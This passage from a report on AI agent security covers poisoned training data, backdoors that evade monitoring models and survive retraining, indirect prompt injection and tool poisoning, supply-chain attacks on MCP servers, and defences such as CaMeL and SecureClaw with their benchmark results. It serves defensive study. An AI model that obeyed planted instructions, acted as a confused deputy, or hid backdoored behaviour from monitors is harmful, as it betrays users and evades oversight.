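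None of the three reports covers the LiteLLM compromise of March 2026, because their data end earlier. Reports published in 2027 will be the first that could show whether it affected the totals.

### Attacks made with AI

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public tracker, held 289 entries on 17 November 2026. It lists cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI, or probably did, so the total is not a count of hacked AI systems. Many entries are frauds in which criminals imitated somebody's voice or face.

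The tracker grades its evidence more carefully than most, rating 146 entries as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Only 57 entries have two or more independent publishers. Entries rose from 80 for 2025 to 177 for the first ten and a half months of 2026, but according to the site, these are counts of published reports, which show what people noticed and wrote up.

A few entries are also attacks on AI systems. In at least three from 2024 and early 2025, criminals took over other people's paid access to AI models. A count of attacks on AI that kept these and discarded the fake-voice entries would still miss every attack in which nobody used AI, such as a poisoned tool description typed by hand.

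The evidence for the same year can therefore look very different depending on whether the question is about attacks made with AI or attacks on AI. For attacks made with AI, the tracker has 177 entries in 2026, and IBM estimates that AI played a part in one in four malicious breaches. For attacks on AI, IBM's figure is over 20 per cent of breached organisations, and a few dozen cases have been carefully described. The two IBM figures are similar in size but measure different things, and a single breach could count towards both.

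### Attacks that leave little evidence

When someone alters a software package, the registry records when it was uploaded, investigators can compare its code with the original, and a log may show the use of a stolen credential. Successful poisoning of training data may leave no comparable evidence, because the attacker never breaks into the developer's systems and the original web page may have changed by the time anyone looks. If a backdoor later makes the model behave strangely, the developer may mistake this for an ordinary error.

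Suppose outsiders attack 200 AI systems in a year, half by stealing credentials and half by poisoning data. If investigators recognise 50 of the thefts and one of the poisonings, a database of known attacks will contain 51 entries, 98 per cent of them thefts. This hypothetical example shows how a difference in detection could produce nearly all of the gap between recorded thefts and recorded poisonings.

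Ordinary faults can also be mistaken for attacks. One respondent in the survey of 139 practitioners described a malware detector that had become worse after training on new data, which looked like poisoning. The cause was a badly configured filter that had let in too many examples of one kind of malware. An organisation without the time to investigate might have reported an attack.

Evidence of conventional attacks disappears too. Many companies keep logs for 90 days, but intruders who used one backdoor program went undetected for an average of 393 days, according to Mandiant. Organisations learned of the break-in from the attackers in 14 per cent of Mandiant's investigations and in 44 per cent of its ransomware cases. Someone who has poisoned a model has good reason to stay silent, unlike an extortionist, who must contact the victim to be paid.

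Indirect prompt injection falls between these extremes. Researchers can search the web and count planted text, but showing that an agent obeyed it requires a record of what the agent read and did, which the company running the agent may not keep or may not want to publish.

Bieringer and colleagues propose an independent body to oversee reports of AI security incidents and advise the organisations affected. Companies could then report cases that they now keep private, but the body would often struggle to verify them. Researchers can usually repeat an attack on public software by running the same version, whereas repeating one on an AI system may require the model or its training data, which companies treat as trade secrets.

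## Tests of defences

Incident records seldom include the attacks that a defence stopped, so most evidence about defences comes from controlled tests. Defences tested only against fixed attacks have often looked stronger than they were. Researchers can compare agent designs on public benchmarks, but much of what is known about protecting software comes from a few incidents.

### Training data

A provenance record states where each item in a dataset came from and when the developer collected it. If the record also holds a checksum for each item, anyone who downloads the dataset later can discard whatever has changed. This would block the lapsed-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues described, because a substituted picture has a different checksum. It would also discard some harmless pictures, because a website that resizes a picture changes its checksum. The check detects only changes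 made after collection, so it misses a comment that was already harmful when someone posted it.

Filtering tries to remove harmful items whatever their history. If a filter removes a share r of the poisoned documents, an attacker who needs n of them to survive has to plant about

n ÷ (1 − r)

Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents in their experiments. If a filter removed 99 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker would have to plant 25,000 for 250 to remain. This makes the attack more work but still possible. Filters can also raise false alarms. In a dataset of 100 million documents, a filter that wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000 would flag about 100,000 of them alongside the 250 poisoned ones. A developer could delete them all with little loss, but people could hardly review so many to find out whether an attack had taken place.

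Developers can also check the finished model by looking for unusual patterns in its weights or by having a second model monitor its behaviour. Boisvert and colleagues tried two monitoring models and one weight-based method on their poisoned agents, and none detected or prevented the harmful behaviour. Three methods are too few to settle whether such checks can work. Further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors either, since some survived it. Developers can still limit the damage from an undetected backdoor by restricting the agent's permissions. For example, an agent without permission to download programs cannot carry out a hidden instruction to do so.

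### Signatures, publishing credentials and file formats

A digital signature lets users check that a file came from the holder of a particular key and has not changed since it was signed. Short-lived credentials protect the earlier step of publishing the file. A project's build system gets a credential from the registry that soon expires, so the project does not have to store a long-lived password that could be stolen.

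LiteLLM adopted both measures after the March attack, and in the October attack the attacker had to take over the release process itself. Two incidents are not a controlled comparison, but this change is consistent with how the measures work. They make it harder for an outsider to publish under a project's name, but they don't check what the project's own system builds.

Kraishan notes that the MCP registry largely lacks the signing, provenance records and automated malware review that older package registries developed over a decade. Gaire and colleagues recommend signed tool definitions, though a signature does not protect against a hostile owner.

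Model formats that store only numbers protect against harmful programs without anyone having to recognise one. But a model in such a format can still contain a backdoor.

### Fixing one package and fixing everything it needs

Pinning means telling a computer to install one exact version of a program and ignore newer ones. The security company Corelight found that pinning often covers less than people think.

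*Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a workstation in Corelight's lab that ran one fixed release of an MCP server. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including a cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

Pinning the server had locked only the server's own code. A server depends on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, and its author may accept a range of versions, such as 2.0 or later. Whenever the launcher rebuilt the server's environment, it selected these packages again from the public registry. It ignored the project's lock file, which lists the exact version and checksum of every package, including indirect dependencies.

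Attackers can exploit this gap without modifying the server itself. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* describes a campaign that hijacked 18 JavaScript packages that MCP's official TypeScript kit indirectly depended on. A developer who had pinned only the kit's version could still have received the hijacked packages.

The risk to one machine depends on how often it rebuilds. Corelight's workstation did so about every two days. The altered LiteLLM releases were available for 152 minutes in March, so if the server had depended on LiteLLM, the chance of a rebuild in that period would have been about 5 per cent (2.5 hours ÷ 48). That is small for one workstation, but an attacker can reach thousands. A compromise could also do a lot of damage, because the MCP servers on this workstation connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

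Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended setup fetched packages from a public registry, either at every launch or at each installation or rebuild. Kraishan's corrected figure for servers with unpinned packages was only 2.75 per cent. The figures probably differ because Kraishan's scanner looked for risky lines in a server's files, whereas Corelight checked what the recommended setup would fetch. Corelight's 35 servers are also not a random sample.

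Freezing all package versions worked in Corelight's own test. The team installed five servers once from lock files and launched them directly. Over two weeks the servers started 457 times, and their packages matched the original list every time. However, frozen software also misses fixes. When the team froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages were important for security.

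Someone therefore has to keep a frozen list up to date. Docker says it pins each server in its MCP catalogue to a particular version of the source code, has AI agents review every proposed update, and leaves the final decision to people. These agents read code written by strangers, so instructions planted in it could mislead them too.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current job requires. The travel agency could replace its assistant's general key to the booking system with one that works only for the customer whose email the assistant is answering. The assistant could then no longer act as a confused deputy by changing a stranger's reservation. Isolation limits code in a similar way. OWASP's *MCP04:2025* advises running third-party plug-ins in a container with restricted access to files and the network.

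Neither measure depends on recognising an attack, but both have to leave a tool enough access to do its job. An email tool must send email, so isolation would not have stopped the false Postmark server from copying messages. Narrow permissions also take work to set up and maintain. In both the Amazon Q case and the October attack on LiteLLM, the intruder used a token that gave more access than its purpose required.

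*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) tested a design that limits both what an agent sees and what it does. For example, when an agent has to send an invoice to a manager, a gateway outside the model stores the invoice and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary. The agent asks to send the item with that number to the manager's address, and a policy program approves or rejects that exact request. A separate program, the only one able to send email, checks the approval and then replaces the number with the invoice. If the recipient has changed since approval, the program does not send the email.

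SecureClaw was tested on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, messaging, banking and travel tasks in which some of the material contains planted instructions. Attacks succeeded in 0.64 per cent of 629 cases, compared with 31.48 per cent for an undefended agent. Success at ordinary tasks fell from 70.1 to 60.8 per cent.

A second benchmark measured leaks of private data, including leaks between agents. SecureClaw reduced the share of cases with a leak from 94 to 3 per cent. Faramesh, a system that checks actions before they run, left it at 94 per cent. This supports Ma and Schmid's argument that controlling actions does not keep data private once an agent has read it.

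All these results come from GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Newer models resist more of the attacks on their own, so SecureClaw would probably prevent fewer additional attacks. The design also depends on good policies, because the system will carry out a harmful action if its policy allows it.

### Approval by a person

An application can also ask its user for approval before a tool runs. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that connect to MCP servers. Only 37.2 per cent required this approval.

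A more common control, found in 77.2 per cent of applications, was a list that let the user switch servers or tools on or off. Once a tool is on, the model can call it without further approval. One application in five had neither control, so the model's tool calls ran unchecked. Most applications (90.8 per cent) kept logs, which help people investigate an attack but do not prevent it.

MCP only recommends such approval, and most developers in the study chose not to build it in. The figures do not show what share of users have this protection, because a little-used tool counts as much as a popular product. A language model classified most of the applications, although its labels were 96.5 per cent accurate in a manual check of 30. The 37.2 per cent includes applications that stop requesting approval for a tool once the user has approved it permanently.

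Frequent requests also cause confirmation fatigue, in which people approve without reading. An application could ask less often if it could identify the actions that outside text might have influenced, but this requires tracking where its data came from.

### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps such a record. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide an assistant's work between two models. One plans the work without ever reading outside text, and the other reads outside text but cannot use tools.

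In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks the assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model receives the request but not the email. It writes a short program with three steps: fetch the last email, find Bob's address in it, and send the reminder to that address.
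2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted.
3. The reading model extracts an address. It can return only something in the form of an email address, and it has no tools.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user already trusts, it sends the reminder. Otherwise it can ask the user.

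Text in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the planning model finished writing the program before anyone opened the email. The email can still affect which address step 3 returns, so CaMeL adds labels and policies to Willison's original division.

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that the original evaluation counted two attacks as successful. One involved a payment requested in a document, a case CaMeL's designers considered outside its scope. In the other, the benchmark wrongly counted a quoted hotel review as a successful attack.

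### Why CaMeL completes fewer tasks

Reports differ widely on how much defences such as CaMeL reduce an agent's performance on ordinary tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss from defences of this kind at up to 30 per cent. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policies switched on, it blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs (37.5 per cent), about half as many as with the policies off.

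Much of the difference comes from the policies and the choice of tasks. When a user asks an assistant to pay the bill in a file, the payment details have to come from outside data, which a strict policy forbids. CaMeL can also struggle with tasks where the right steps depend on what the assistant finds, because it plans before reading. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most defences cannot handle such tasks, and that 33 of the 41 it reviewed need extra computing.

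Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that the usual comparison is also unfair. It counts a task as failed whenever the defended agent would need a person's approval, but lets the undefended agent act without asking. If both must get approval for risky actions, tracking data becomes an advantage. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals across the AgentDojo tasks it completed. Microsoft's FIDES, which tracks data much as CaMeL does, needed 18.8 and completed about as many tasks.

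Their own agent, Prudentia, tells the planning model what the policies are, so that it can look for a compliant plan. It can also ask the user to approve a whole document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1 per cent of tasks with o3-mini, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for the agent that always asked. The researchers assumed that a person would recognise and reject every harmful request. Asking less often should help people do this, but the researchers did not test it on people.

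### Successors to CaMeL

Other researchers have tried to make CaMeL more useful or extend it to new settings. Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori, in which a program must explicitly mark where it treats outside data as trusted. They produced a machine-checked proof that the underlying system enforces its labels. The proof does not cover a decision to trust the wrong document, and Randori's only two failures occurred when the user had asked it to make whatever payment a file listed.

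Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, studied systems in which one agent assigns work to others. CaMeL's labels normally apply only within a single agent. The paper's version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data to the next agent separately, and that agent's planning model sees only the instructions. The researchers tested five models without any security policies, so the results measure only whether attackers could change the agents' steps.

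| Design | Tests | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with policies | AgentDojo banking tasks | None | 37.5% |
| Randori | AgentDojo banking tasks | 2 of 1,296 | About twice CaMeL's share |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | AgentDojo adapted for several agents; separate set of industrial tasks | 0.2%, compared with 12.9% undefended | 21.6 points below undefended |
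| multi-CaMeL | The same two sets | 0.0%, compared with 12.9% undefended | 24.8 points below undefended |

In the last two rows, the attack rates come from the adapted AgentDojo and the loss of usefulness from the industrial tasks.

Without a defence, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time on average, but the rate varied widely between models: 36.1 per cent on GPT-4.1, 24.6 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5 per cent on Claude Fable 5 and zero on GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore had almost no attacks to prevent on the two strongest models, yet it reduced the models' success on the industrial tasks by an average of 13.4 points. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's perfect score may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. The best reason to use CaMeL with a strong model is that CaMeL protects it even when it fails to recognise an attack.

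Two other papers extend CaMeL. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) check the whole plan against rules before any tool runs, so that a problem isn't discovered halfway through a job. A rule might require approval at some point before a payment. If a plan could break a rule, the checker returns the sequence of steps that would do so, and the planning model tries to repair the plan. The checker simplifies loops, however, and may reject some safe plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer screen. The planning model writes out the possible branches before seeing the screen, and a second model reads the screenshots.

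All these designs leave some attacks possible. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL trusts the user's initial request, which may itself contain text copied from elsewhere, and that an attacker can still influence the content of an answer. For example, a misleading email can produce a misleading summary even if the assistant takes no forbidden action. CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia also trust the tools themselves, so tool poisoning is outside their scope, even though the planning model reads the tools' descriptions before it writes the plan.

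### What the protocols require

Protocol rules on authorisation determine who may use a server or agent, but do not cover the text it sends. In the November 2025 version of the MCP specification, authorisation was optional. A server that used it over the internet had to follow OAuth and accept only credentials issued for that server. In the July 2026 version, each request carries a client identity, but the client chooses this name itself, so it does not prove who the client is.

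Padilla's survey of running servers found that rules alone have not produced consistent practice. Kraishan argues that safer defaults would be the easiest improvement. Server software would accept connections only from its own machine and require authentication unless the developer chose otherwise.

In A2A, an agent must check each request against the identification rules on its card. Each agent decides for itself what an identified caller may do. A company can choose to sign its agent's card so that others can detect a forged or altered copy.

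A verified identity does not guarantee that a request originated with someone entitled to make it. Multi-CaMeL addresses this problem only if every agent keeps outside data separate. That is feasible when one organisation runs all the agents. Over A2A, the agents may belong to different companies, which cannot see how each other's agents handle the data they receive.
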